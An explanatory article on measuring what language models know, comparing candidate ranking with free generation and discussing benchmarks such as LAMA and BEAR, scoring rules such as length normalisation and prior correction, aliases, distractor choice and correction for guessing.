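# Candidate ranking and free generation as tests of what language models know

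## Two ways to test whether a language model knows a fact

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns to do this from large collections of writing and retains facts in the process, so it can often complete "The capital of France is" correctly without a search engine. Researchers measure how many facts a model has retained in two main ways. In candidate ranking, the model scores each answer in a fixed set chosen by the tester, and the fact counts as known if the right answer scores highest. In free generation, the model writes its own answer without being given options, and the tester marks it. Both methods give a percentage of facts known, but the two percentages can differ widely for the same model and the same facts.

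### Facts, prompts and probabilities

Testers usually take their facts from a knowledge base, most often Wikidata, a free database run alongside Wikipedia. It stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Uganda, capital, Kampala). The object is the answer under test. The tester writes a template for each relation, such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]", then replaces [X] with the subject and leaves out the object. The resulting text, "The capital of Uganda is", is the prompt given to the model. The same template works for every country, so a few dozen templates yield tens of thousands of prompts.

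Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The splits can look arbitrary. In an example from *BEAR*, a benchmark of relational facts (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), one version of Google's model BERT keeps "Togo" whole, while the version that distinguishes capital letters splits it into "To" and "go".

Causal models, the family that includes GPT and Llama, read from left to right. At each position they give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of a longer text, and adding their logarithms gives its log-likelihood. If a model's vocabulary splits Kampala into two tokens, for instance, then

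log p(Kampala | prompt) = log p(Kamp | prompt) + log p(ala | prompt, Kamp).

Masked models such as BERT instead learn to fill gaps using the words on both sides. This difference matters for templates such as "___ and Tokyo are twin cities", an example from Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*. A masked model can use "Tokyo" to fill the gap, but a causal model has to fill it without any preceding words.

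Generating text is straightforward for a causal model, which repeatedly chooses a token and adds it to the text. A masked model has no such built-in procedure. As Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues explain in *X-FACTR* (2020), a benchmark in 23 languages, the tester has to decide how many mask tokens to insert for an answer of unknown length, and in what order to fill them.

### One fact through both tests

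Wiland and colleagues illustrate ranking with the capital of Uganda. They fill the template with four cities and have a model score each complete sentence. The log-likelihood is -6.2 for Kampala, -7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, -8.4 for Thimphu and -9.8 for Buenos Aires. Numbers closer to zero mean more probable text, so the model ranks Kampala first and passes the test for this fact. The Kampala sentence is about two and a half times as probable as the runner-up, because their scores differ by 0.9 (e to the power 0.9 is about 2.5).

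Now suppose a causal model is given only the words "The capital of Uganda is" and continues the text. In this invented example, it assigns a probability of 20% to "a" as the next token, 5% to the first piece of "Entebbe" (the seat of government under British rule), 3% to the first piece of "Kampala", and far less than 1% to the first pieces of the other three capitals. Greedy decoding, the simplest way of producing text, takes the most probable token at every step. It therefore takes "a", and the sentence may continue as "a city of great natural beauty" without naming the capital. If the tester rewords the prompt to ask for only a name, "a" may become improbable, in which case the model writes "Entebbe".

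The marker counts both answers as wrong, but neither contradicts the ranking, because the model ranks Kampala above Thimphu throughout. The ranking never compared Kampala with "a" or with Entebbe. If the tester had included Entebbe among the candidates, the model might well have failed the ranking test too.

A ranking score depends on which candidates the tester supplies and how the tester scores them, including whether the scoring adjusts for the extra tokens in long answers. A generation score depends on the decoding method, the length limit, and the marking rule. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the tester must decide whether "guitars" and "a guitar" both count when the reference answer is "guitar".

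The prompt matters in both tests, though its effect is most visible in generated text. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on invented capitals, all stated as "The capital of X is Y". The model then generated 99.5% of the tested capitals after "The capital of X is" and none after "- Capital of X:". When the researchers instead ranked each right answer against a pool of 2,000 capitals, the accuracy gap between the two prompts still grew towards its maximum as training went on. Yet the facts were in the network, because replacing a single internal state, just before the answer, raised generation accuracy after the failing prompt to 96%.

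### LAMA and its one-token answers

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues began the modern form of this testing with a benchmark called LAMA. They say a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. The largest part of LAMA holds 34,039 Wikidata facts in 41 relations, with one handwritten template per relation. The best of the six models they tested, BERT-large, ranked the right token first for 32.3% of these facts on average, and for 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capitals.

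Petroni and colleagues had every model rank the same 21,000 or so tokens, which all the models' vocabularies shared, because the right token is less likely to rank first in a longer list. BERT's full vocabulary had about 30,000 tokens, and another model's had about 800,000.

When the answer is a single token, ranking and generation are nearly the same. Sorting 21,000 tokens by probability and picking the first is ranking with a very large candidate set, and it is also how a model generates one token by greedy decoding. Petroni and colleagues use both "rank" and "generate" for it.

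Even so, counting only the top-ranked token as correct was a harsh criterion. BERT-large was marked wrong for completing "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" instead of "dog", and for assigning the Australian politician Gordon Scholes to "Labour" instead of "Labor". It was also marked wrong on the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, for which it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence, with log probabilities that both round to -1.8. How many facts BERT-large appeared to know depended on the cutoff. It ranked the right token first for about a third of them, in the top ten for around 60%, and in the top hundred for 80%.

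Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better template might have drawn out more. That argument holds for the choice of template, but it doesn't show that every correct prediction reflects knowledge. They also warned that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

The restriction to single tokens was deliberate. Generating longer answers brings in extra settings, such as how many partial answers to keep in play and how strongly to penalise repetition, and Petroni and colleagues feared that these would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. But the price was high, and it rose as newer models split words differently. Wiland and colleagues counted how many LAMA items a tester must discard, because the answer takes more than one token, for two models of the RoBERTa family (successors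 of BERT):

| Relation | Discarded for xlm-roberta-base | Discarded for roberta-base |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 30.85% | 45.13% |
| Capital of a country | 45.80% | 89.76% |
| Musical instrument | 58.69% | 100.00% |
| Mean over relations | 31.73% | 62.86% |

Wiland and colleagues also checked a list of 194 country names and found that RoBERTa splits 88% of them into multiple tokens. A comparison of several models excludes even more items, because it can use only those whose answers are a single token in every model.

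Limiting a test to one-token answers also skews which facts remain. Words with their own token are frequent ones, so the remaining answers tend to be countries and large cities. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) note in *KAMEL*, a later benchmark, that these are easier to predict. More than 75% of the Wikidata facts that Jiang and colleagues drew on have answers of several tokens, and a one-token test reveals little about whether a model knows them.

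Two of the six models in the original LAMA study were causal, meaning they processed text from left to right. Wiland and colleagues therefore go too far in making a second common complaint about LAMA, that it does not work for causal models at all. Zhao and colleagues' milder claim, that a fill-in-the-gap format underestimates causal models, is easier to defend.

### Two lines of benchmarks

LAMA's procedure doesn't extend to longer answers because there are too many possible strings to score. A vocabulary of 21,000 tokens gives about 441 million two-token strings and over nine trillion three-token strings. A tester has to either narrow the possibilities to a list of sensible answers or let the model search for a probable string and accept the result. From about 2020, some researchers took the first approach and others took the second.

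Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) used candidate ranking in *Multilingual LAMA*. They translated LAMA's facts into 53 languages and queried a multilingual version of BERT. When the model could complete "[X] was born in" freely, it gave years, which fit the sentence but don't show whether it knows the birthplace. So they restricted the choice to the objects that occur with the relation anywhere in the data, in this case cities, and called this typed querying. Average accuracy on answers of several tokens rose from 3% to 17%.

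They argue for the restriction because an open query tests more than factual knowledge, such as whether the model has guessed what kind of answer the template requires. Grammar also causes problems, since French needs a different preposition for Cyprus, Mexico and India, but LAMA allows only one template per relation. This is a fair point, though the jump from 3% to 17% has more than one cause. A short list of cities rules out years as answers, but it also rules out most other wrong answers, so even a model that was guessing would make some of the gain. Researchers still use ranking. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) sets each right answer against four wrong ones, which in its harder version are chosen to be close to the truth, such as a country's largest city that is not the capital.

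The other line of work had models generate their answers. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) trained a model called T5 to answer questions without consulting documents, a task it named closed-book question answering. Jiang and colleagues developed ways for masked models to fill several gaps in a row, and found accuracies below 15% even in English, where accuracy on earlier one-token tests had exceeded 30%. Kalo and Fichtel built their benchmark for causal models, which produce answers in the expected format much more readily if the prompt contains worked examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) uses LAMA's facts to test generation. It gives models prompts such as "Berlin is the capital of" and marks a response correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the generated text.

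Researchers still use both ranking and free generation, partly for practical reasons. *LLaMA* (2023) uses both, picking the most probable option on multiple-choice tasks and having the model generate text on others. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) points out that a tester can read log-likelihoods even from a freshly trained model that does not reliably follow a question-and-answer format. Ranking requires access to these log-likelihoods, but companies that sell closed models often withhold them. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, therefore ranks answers for open-weight models and has closed models generate text, so the scores for the two groups come from different procedures.

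The choice of test matters because the two can give different results, and some strong claims about knowledge rest on scores alone. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions about who holds an office. The models scored a former holder above the successor on a little over half of the questions. The researchers then selected the questions where a model gave the successor's name a high enough probability once the prompt included a date. Of these, 4 to 10% were conflict cases, in which the former holder scored higher without the date and the successor scored higher with it. A one-line date prefix put the successor first in 61 to 81% of the conflict cases, and the researchers conclude that in such cases the model already contained the newer fact. Their measure compares the scores of two names and does not require the model to write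 either one.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models simple prompts and scored them by both free generation and candidate ranking. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models named the right author for 0% of the books when they wrote freely. Every model scored at least 50% on every relation when it had to choose between the right answer and one wrong one. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lean towards the correct answer. But random guessing between two candidates would average 50%, so only the part of a score above that is evidence of such a leaning.

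Suppose a model picks a book's author over one random name well above chance, yet never writes the author's name in free generation. The link between book and author may be in its parameters, and the prompt may have failed to bring it out. Or the model may favor the right name only slightly, enough to rank it above one random name but too little to help anyone who asks. When candidate ranking and free generation disagree like this, which one correctly measures what the model knows, and in what sense of "knows"?

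## How candidate answers are scored and ranked

In candidate ranking, a model assigns a probability to every token of every candidate answer, and the tester combines these into one score per answer. Testers use several scoring rules, which can put different answers first for the same model, prompt and candidates. The scoring rule is therefore one possible reason when ranking and free generation give different answers to a factual question.

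### Adding the log probabilities

The simplest rule ranks the answers by log-likelihood, the sum of their tokens' log probabilities. For an answer a after a prompt x,

sum(a) = log p(a | x)

The sum of a candidate's token log-probabilities is the log of the probability that the model would continue the prompt with exactly that string if it sampled freely, so this score stays close to what free generation does. If the model spreads its probability over several ways of writing the same name, only the listed way counts. The score also tends to be higher for short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

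In the Uganda example, Wiland and colleagues scored whole sentences. In a causal model, scoring only the answer gives the same ranking when the answer comes last, because

log p(x, a) = log p(x) + log p(a | x)

and log p(x) is the same for every candidate. The model scores "The capital of Uganda is" before it reaches the name, so those words add the same amount to the Kampala sentence and the Thimphu sentence. (A full stop after the name makes the equality slightly inexact, since its probability depends on the name.)

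The answer-token score and the whole-sentence score differ when the answer comes first. One template in Wiland and colleagues' benchmark, BEAR, is "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", where [Y] is the country to find and [X] is the city. The answer-token score would measure only how likely a sentence is to open with "France", whatever the city. The whole-sentence score also includes the probability of "Paris" after "France has its governmental seat in", which tests whether the model knows the fact. But it still includes the probability of opening with "France", so it favors countries that are mentioned often.

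### Dividing by length

Length normalisation divides the sum by n, the number of tokens in the answer:

mean(a) = sum(a) / n

The usual argument for averaging token log-probabilities instead of summing them, repeated in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), is that a sum may favour the shortest candidate simply because it has fewer terms. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observe that the mean became standard because it performed better, with little explanation of why. They suggest that models may waste some probability on irrelevant tokens at every step, which lowers the scores of long answers more, or that the token count may roughly measure how rare a string is, since most tokens in common tokenisers' vocabularies are about equally frequent.

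The mean log-probability works well if every token is about equally hard to predict, but the tokens of a name often aren't. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and the last token is nearly certain given the first two. Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 1% and the other two nearly 100%, while the single token "gift" gets 5%. The summed log-probabilities are -4.6 for "souvenir" and -3.0 for "gift". The means are -1.5 and -3.0, so the mean ranks "souvenir" first even though the model is five times as likely to write "gift".

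This also happens in practice. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of verb agreement, two-token singular verbs always had a higher mean score than one-token plural verbs after the early stages of training. *LBR* (2026) describes the same problem in models that recommend products, where near-certain "ghost tokens" raise the average score of a long title.

The mean also depends on the tokeniser. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) points out that two models that give every string the same probability can still get different means if they split the strings differently. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes removes that dependence, but not the advantage of predictable endings, since the letters of "uvenir" still add to the length.

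### Subtracting the prior

Holtzman and colleagues argue that length is only part of the problem. A model divides its probability among all possible strings, including other ways of expressing the right answer. They call this surface form competition. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model would give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the tester replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A."

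Their remedy is to subtract the score that the same answer gets after a neutral prompt x0, which keeps the type of task but drops the question:

corrected(a) = log p(a | x) - log p(a | x0)

One scoring rule compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt, which was "? the answer is:" for a set of common-sense questions. The result measures how much more probable the question makes the answer, which is the pointwise mutual information between the question and the answer. The rule treats the neutral score as irrelevant, which assumes that an answer is common or rare only because of how people write.

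Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on 16 sets of questions. With the largest GPT-3 model, prior correction came first or tied for first on 62.5% of them. But the best rule varied a lot from test to test, as these accuracies for the same model show:

| Test | Sum | Mean | Prior correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
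| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

In HellaSwag, a model wrote the wrong endings, and many of them are strange even without the context. Prior correction discards this clue that an ending is wrong. In ARC Easy, many right answers are stock phrases that are probable even without the question, so subtracting the prior penalizes them.

Holtzman and colleagues reversed a cause-and-effect test to check that competition between strings caused the errors. Normally the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, each option comes first and the model scores the same words, "the bar closed", after it. With only one string to score, there is no competition, and all three rules give the same ranking. In their worked example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the ordinary score from about -16 to -20 but left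 the reversed score at about -12.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the sum does worse than prior correction. Their accuracy figures support this less well than the example does. If competition were the main problem, reversing the test should have raised the sum to the level of prior correction. For the largest GPT-3 model, the sum scored 85.2% on the normal test and 83.6% on the reversed one, against 89.2% for prior correction. The researchers attribute this shortfall to less natural phrasing, which is possible. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that printing the options in the prompt moved nearly all of the models' probability onto them but did not always raise accuracy.

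### Three rules, three winners

The following invented scores for three candidates show how far the rules can diverge.

| Answer | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Score after neutral prompt | Prior-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | **-3.0** | -3.0 | -2.5 | -0.5 |
| B | 3 | -4.2 | **-1.4** | -4.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | -5.0 | -2.5 | -9.0 | **4.0** |

A ranks first by the sum, and the model would write it about seven times as often as C. B ranks first by the mean because its total is spread over three tokens. C ranks first after prior correction because the question makes it about 55 times (e^4) as probable as it was after the neutral prompt, and makes A slightly less probable.

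The scores alone don't show which rule is right. Prior correction may reveal knowledge that the sum misses, if C is an unusual name for the correct entity, but if C is a rare string that happens to share a word with the question, its high corrected score reflects only that overlap. In both cases, the model will probably not generate C when someone asks it this question.

### Scoring with masked models

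A masked model has no left-to-right chain of probabilities to add up. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) uses a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The tester hides one token of the sentence at a time, records the log probability that the model gives the hidden token with all the others visible, and adds up the results:

PLL(S) = Σ log p(s_t | all tokens of S except s_t)

The total is not the log of the sentence's probability, because each token helps to predict the others. It can still rank sentences, but Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that it inflates the scores of words that the tokeniser splits. For example, "souvenir" becomes "so", "uven" and "ir". The "so" is hard to predict in most sentences, but easy when the model can see the other two pieces. On the paper's test sentences, longer sentences tended to get higher scores,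 whereas with GPT-2 they tended to get lower ones.

The fix is to hide the current token and all later tokens of the same word, so that the model has to predict the tokens of "souvenir" from left to right. Hiding the whole word at every step overcorrected by penalising words that are split into several tokens. The fix raised RoBERTa-base's score on a grammar benchmark from 85.4% to 86.7%, and the scores of three other models by 0.2 to 1.0 points. It works only within words. When a model scores "Buenos", it can still see "Aires", so names of several words keep some of the advantage.

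With a masked model, scoring the whole sentence is also not equivalent to scoring only the answer. The model uses the answer as context when it scores each of the other words, so the score of "Uganda" changes with the capital that follows. When Wiland and colleagues scored only the answer tokens, accuracy fell significantly. Scoring the whole sentence is slow because the model has to process it once per token. BERT-base took about four times as long as a GPT-2 model of similar size.

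### The sum against the mean on BEAR

BEAR applies these rules to facts, using 7,731 items in 60 relations, with three templates for each relation. Wiland and colleagues started from the 234 relations in Kalo and Fichtel's benchmark and removed those whose facts change over time, such as where a person lives, or whose lists of answers in Wikidata are often incomplete. They also removed subjects that reveal the answer, such as the Apple Watch in a question about its maker. The candidates for an item are the possible answers to its relation, about 23 on average in relations where several subjects share an answer. Each answer is correct equally often within its relation.

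They tested 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and averaged accuracy over the three templates. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Type | Parameters | BEAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | causal | 13 billion | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | causal | 7 billion | 65.4% |
| OPT-30b | causal | 30 billion | 47.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | causal | 1.6 billion | 26.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 355 million | 21.5% |
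| GPT-2 medium | causal | 355 million | 19.0% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | masked | 279 million | 11.4% |
| Random guessing | | | 4.7% |

Larger models did better within each family. Wiland and colleagues also found that masked models did slightly better than causal models of the same size, as with RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 medium. But the masked models were scored by pseudo-log-likelihood and the causal models by true log-likelihood, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence about what the models know.

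As a check, the BEAR paper tested two models with GPT-2's architecture that were trained only on medical abstracts. They scored 10.8% and 13.6%, well below comparable GPT-2 models, as expected if BEAR measures general knowledge. Both scores are still more than twice the chance rate, perhaps because the abstracts contain some of the facts or because the models can rule out some candidates without knowing the answer.

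The wording of a template could greatly affect accuracy. BERT-base identified the country from its capital in 63% and 65% of cases with two templates, but only 20% with the "governmental seat" template. The Llama-2 models showed no such drop. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how training examples affect predictions, uses a stricter criterion, counting a fact as learned only if the right answer ranks first with all three templates.

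Wiland and colleagues found that the sum tends to beat the mean on BEAR, and they recommend it for both types of model. They explain the result with the "souvenir" example. Each answer in BEAR is right equally often, so a scoring rule gains nothing on average by preferring short names or any other fixed group of names. This strengthens the finding, because a higher score for the sum then means that it responds better to the subject of the question.

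Others have found the opposite on different material. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared the rules on 15 models and considered which gave the best scores on each task. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, object that a high score doesn't make a rule informative. They tested whether scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. On 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, dividing by the number of characters led narrowly, winning 55% of its comparisons with other rules. Prior correction had a win rate of 66% for separating scores from chance, but only 18% for steady improvement during training. On three larger models, its win rate for separating scores from chance fell to 17%.

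These results conflict with BEAR less than they seem to, because the benchmarks have different kinds of answers. BEAR's answers are mostly names, and a name's token count often reflects how the tokeniser split it. Many other benchmarks have phrases or whole sentences as answers, where each extra word adds real uncertainty and the sum penalises long answers for their length. The large gain from using the mean on HellaSwag fits this explanation, though the machine-written endings may also have contributed.

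Every scoring rule has some bias. *Under the Influence* uses the sum but notes that it favours short answers, and warns that using the mean instead introduces a bias that depends on the tokeniser. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to answers, uses the mean to reduce length bias. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested length normalisation and prior correction on models that answer questions about images. Both methods improved results for answers of one length but worsened them for the other, and average results either improved slightly or got worse.

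Scoring choices can affect which model looks best. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models with two plausible set-ups, and the second largely reversed the order of the first. However, the set-ups differed in five respects, including whether the options appeared in the prompt, so the reversal can't be attributed to length normalisation alone.

### What ranking shows about forgetting and bias

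*LM-PUB-QUIZ* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2025) turned BEAR's method into a software library and used it to study forgetting. The researchers trained BERT further on successive batches of scientific abstracts, mostly in physics. After each batch, they tested it on LAMA's Wikidata facts, both by having it fill the gap from its whole vocabulary, as in the original LAMA study, and by having it rank a fixed set of candidates. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of its starting level, which was 31.3% for filling the gap and 40.5% for ranking.

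| Batches of abstracts | Filling the gap | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 24.1 | 72.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 50.1 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 38.6 |

The model had lost over 95% of its knowledge according to the first test and about 60% according to the second. Its answers help explain the difference. After the training, its top three completions of "The native language of Marie Curie is" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". It had picked up the style of scientific abstracts and continued the sentence in that style instead of naming a language.

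Part of the gap comes from guessing. Ploner and colleagues note that a model with no knowledge would keep about 10% of the starting score on the ranking test and almost nothing on the generation test. If we subtract that 10% from both the starting and final ranking scores, about a third of the above-chance performance remains. That is still far more than the 4% that remains on the generation test, so guessing doesn't explain most of the gap.

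The library can also show which answers a model favors regardless of the question. Ploner and colleagues had models choose a continent for generic subjects such as "it" or "the region" in place of real locations. RoBERTa-base leaned towards South America and Antarctica, while GPT-2 and Mistral-7B leaned towards Europe. Prior correction would subtract these preferences. Mistral-7B seemed even more biased than GPT-2 in this test, yet it got 98% of the real locations right, against 62% for GPT-2, so a strong prior does little harm when the model has learned enough about the subject to override it.

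### Several names for one entity

A language model assigns probabilities to strings rather than to the entities in a knowledge base, so an entity with several names has its probability split among them. Suppose a model gives 5% to "New York City", 4% to "NYC", 1% to "the Big Apple" and 6% to "Boston". If the candidate set lists New York only as "New York City", Boston ranks higher. If the probabilities of all three names are added together, New York gets 10% and ranks above Boston.

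One error that Wiland and colleagues list may be an example of this. Llama-2-13b ranked "iOS is developed by Google" above "iOS is developed by Apple Inc". People usually write just "Apple", and any probability the model gave to a sentence ending there didn't count towards the right answer.

The direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the names, or aliases, before ranking:

p(entity | x) = p(name 1 | x) + p(name 2 | x) + …

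To combine the aliases of an answer, the tester has to add their probabilities, not their log probabilities. *RBCorr* (2026) does this on a small scale, combining "Yes" with and without a leading space into one answer. Unlike prior correction, this method needs a list of aliases and misses any name not on it. Overlapping names are also a problem, because the probability of continuing with "New York" already includes the cases where "City" follows, so adding the probability of "New York City" would count those cases twice.

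A fair comparison includes the distractors' aliases too, because otherwise the right answer has several chances to rank first and each distractor has only one.

### Comparing an answer with chance

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, combine the sum over aliases with a form of prior correction. Their measure, KaRR, asks how much more probable the object o becomes when the prompt specifies both the subject s and the relation r. It uses two ratios:

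KaRR_r = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)

KaRR_s = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)

For Shakespeare's occupation, the first compares "playwright" after "Shakespeare worked as a" with its average probability after other statements about Shakespeare, such as "Shakespeare married a". The second compares it with the same occupation prompt for other people. The final score is the geometric mean of the two:

KaRR = √(KaRR_r × KaRR_s)

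Each probability combines several names for the subject and object (such as "Swan of Avon" and "dramatist") with several wordings of the relation. This makes a model less likely to score well if it gets the answer right with only one wording.

KaRR counts a fact as known if its score passes a threshold of 22, without using a candidate set. Dong and colleagues chose this threshold so that the share of facts known to GPT2-XL matched human judgements on a sample of 200 facts. On 410 facts, KaRR's rank correlation with human ratings of GPT2-XL's answers was 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.17 for LAMA's method and 0.32 for averaging the answer's probability over several prompts. Dong and colleagues also made up false facts with common but wrong objects. KaRR counted 1.9% of these as known and LAMA's method 3.8%, while averaging counted none.

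KaRR's fixed threshold makes it undercount facts with common or easily guessed answers. Since P(o | s, r) can't exceed 1, KaRR can't exceed 1 / √(P(o | s) × P(o | r)). If a model gives an answer a probability of 5% from the subject alone and 10% from the relation alone, its score is at most about 14, which is below the threshold even when P(o | s, r) is 1.

The threshold was tuned on GPT2-XL, so it may also suit some models better than others. OPT-175B did best of the 20 models, with 23.1% of facts known. The original GPT, with 0.12 billion parameters, scored 9.6%, ahead of the much larger Falcon-7B at 8.0%. The choice of threshold is one possible reason for this unexpected order.

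### Fluent prompts and inflected answers

All of these rules score text, so bad grammar lowers the score of a true statement. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) tests how much this matters in Multilingual LAMA, whose makers translated the templates and the names separately. For example, the Russian template for birthplaces uses a masculine verb even for women such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, and the Czech template for capital cities uses the word for financial capital.

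They had Llama-2-7B rank the right answer against 50 distractors in four Slavic languages. The prompts came from the original templates, from Google Translate working on whole sentences, or from ChatGPT, which had to keep Wikidata's translations of the names. The table shows how often the right answer came first:

| Prompt | Czech | Russian | Ukrainian | Croatian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.579 | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.707 |
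| Google Translate | 0.670 | 0.586 | 0.525 | 0.704 |
| ChatGPT | 0.615 | 0.545 | 0.492 | 0.653 |

Sentences translated by Google Translate raised the score by nine points in Czech and seven in Russian, but barely changed it in Croatian. For Czech prompts about countries' capitals, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.89 when the prompts used the right word for "capital".

Slavic languages also change the endings of names to fit the sentence, as Russian does with "Stockholm" in "born in Stockholm". Semenov and Sennrich accepted both the inflected and the dictionary form as correct. The inflected form ranked about six to nine places higher on average, even with the clumsy templates. A test that lists only dictionary forms will therefore miss some facts for which the model would rank the inflected answer first.

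The higher scores reflect more than the effect of grammar. Google Translate sometimes added helpful details, such as the fact that a title belongs to a film. The distractors also seem to have come from Wikidata in dictionary form. If so, an inflected right answer could win partly because it was the only candidate that fitted the sentence grammatically. That advantage can't explain all the gains, because scores also rose in languages with little inflection, from 0.547 to 0.786 in Indonesian and from 0.587 to 0.765 in Vietnamese. Semenov and Sennrich attribute those gains mainly to better translations of the relations.

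In a further test, any Wikidata alias of the right answer counted as correct, as well as its English name. All scores rose, and Google Translate's prompts stayed ahead. Some increase was inevitable because the right answer had more chances to rank first.

This method needs the answer at the end of the sentence, which is harder to arrange in languages such as Turkish, Hindi and Japanese, where the verb normally comes last. If the tester cuts such a sentence off before the answer, the prompt loses the verb that states the relation, and the model has to rank the candidates from a prompt that doesn't specify the question.

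## How the choice of candidates changes the score

As the example of Kampala and Entebbe suggested, the result of a ranking test depends on which wrong answers are on the list, even when the prompt and the scoring rule stay the same.

### Extra distractors can only lower a score

Write s(a) for the score that a model gives an answer a after some prompt, and a* for the right answer. Suppose the right answer has the highest score of all possible answers:

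s(a*) > s(a) for every possible answer a other than a*

A candidate set contains only some of the possible answers, so the inequality holds for every distractor in it. The right answer therefore ranks first in any candidate set.

A right answer that ranks first in one candidate set may still be less probable than an answer outside it. For example, a model might give the right city a probability of 2%, one wrong city 30%, and every other city less than 1%. If that wrong city isn't on the list, the right one ranks first and the tester counts the fact as known, even though the model is 15 times as likely to write the wrong city.

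Adding distractors to a candidate set can never turn a fail into a pass, because a right answer that comes first in the longer set also comes first in the shorter one. Accuracy over a whole benchmark therefore either falls or stays the same. Semenov and Sennrich sampled at most 50 distractors per relation to save computing time, which may have made their test easier than ranking against the full pool, but not harder.

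Accuracy can fall steeply as wrong candidates are added. Suppose the right answer outscores 95% of the cities in a large pool. If the wrong candidates are drawn at random from that pool, the right answer ranks first 95% of the time against one of them, 81% against four, about 29% against 24, and less than 1% against 99.

All of this assumes that a candidate's score doesn't depend on the other candidates, which isn't true if the prompt lists the options.

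### When the top-ranked answer isn't the one the model writes

With greedy decoding, a model may not generate the answer that outscores all others. Suppose a model gives "Lima" a probability of 20% and the token "San" 30%, split among San Juan (12%), San José (10%) and San Salvador (8%). Greedy decoding picks "San" because it is the more probable first token, and ends up with "San Juan", although Lima is the most probable full answer. If Lima is correct, the model ranks it first in every candidate set but still generates San Juan. The model generates the correct answer if that answer is San Juan, but it then fails any ranking test that includes Lima.

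Aliases cause a similar mismatch. In the earlier example, New York ranked above Boston only when its three names were counted together. But a model writes one name at a time, and "Boston" was the most probable single name.

The subset argument also holds for length-normalised and prior-corrected scores, as long as each candidate's score stays fixed when the set of candidates changes. These scores are less predictive of what the model will write, as with "souvenir" and "gift".

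### Correcting for guesses

Short lists also make lucky guesses more common. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the candidates. Let K be the share of facts it knows and c the chance rate. The model then gets K right through knowledge, plus a share c of the rest by luck, so its accuracy is

A = K + c(1 - K)

Solving for K gives

K = (A - c) / (1 - c)

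The best model that Wiland and colleagues tested scored 66.9% on BEAR, where the chance rate is 4.7%. Correcting for chance lowers this only to about 65%. On a test with two candidates per question, the same score would fall to about 34%.

Examiners have long used an equivalent rule, which deducts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, a simulation study of medical exams, explains that the deduction is a quarter of a point when a question has five options. A student who guesses blindly then scores zero on average, gaining one point on one question in five and losing a quarter of a point on each of the other four. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models interpret audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately because the number of options varies.

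Correcting for chance can change comparisons within a single benchmark. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 9.4% on BEAR's one-to-one relations and 14.0% on the others, a gap of 4.6 points. But the one-to-one relations have longer candidate lists, so random guessing would score 1.7% on them and 5.1% on the others. After correction, the scores are 7.8% and 9.4%, a gap of 1.6 points, so about two thirds of the original gap came from easier guessing.

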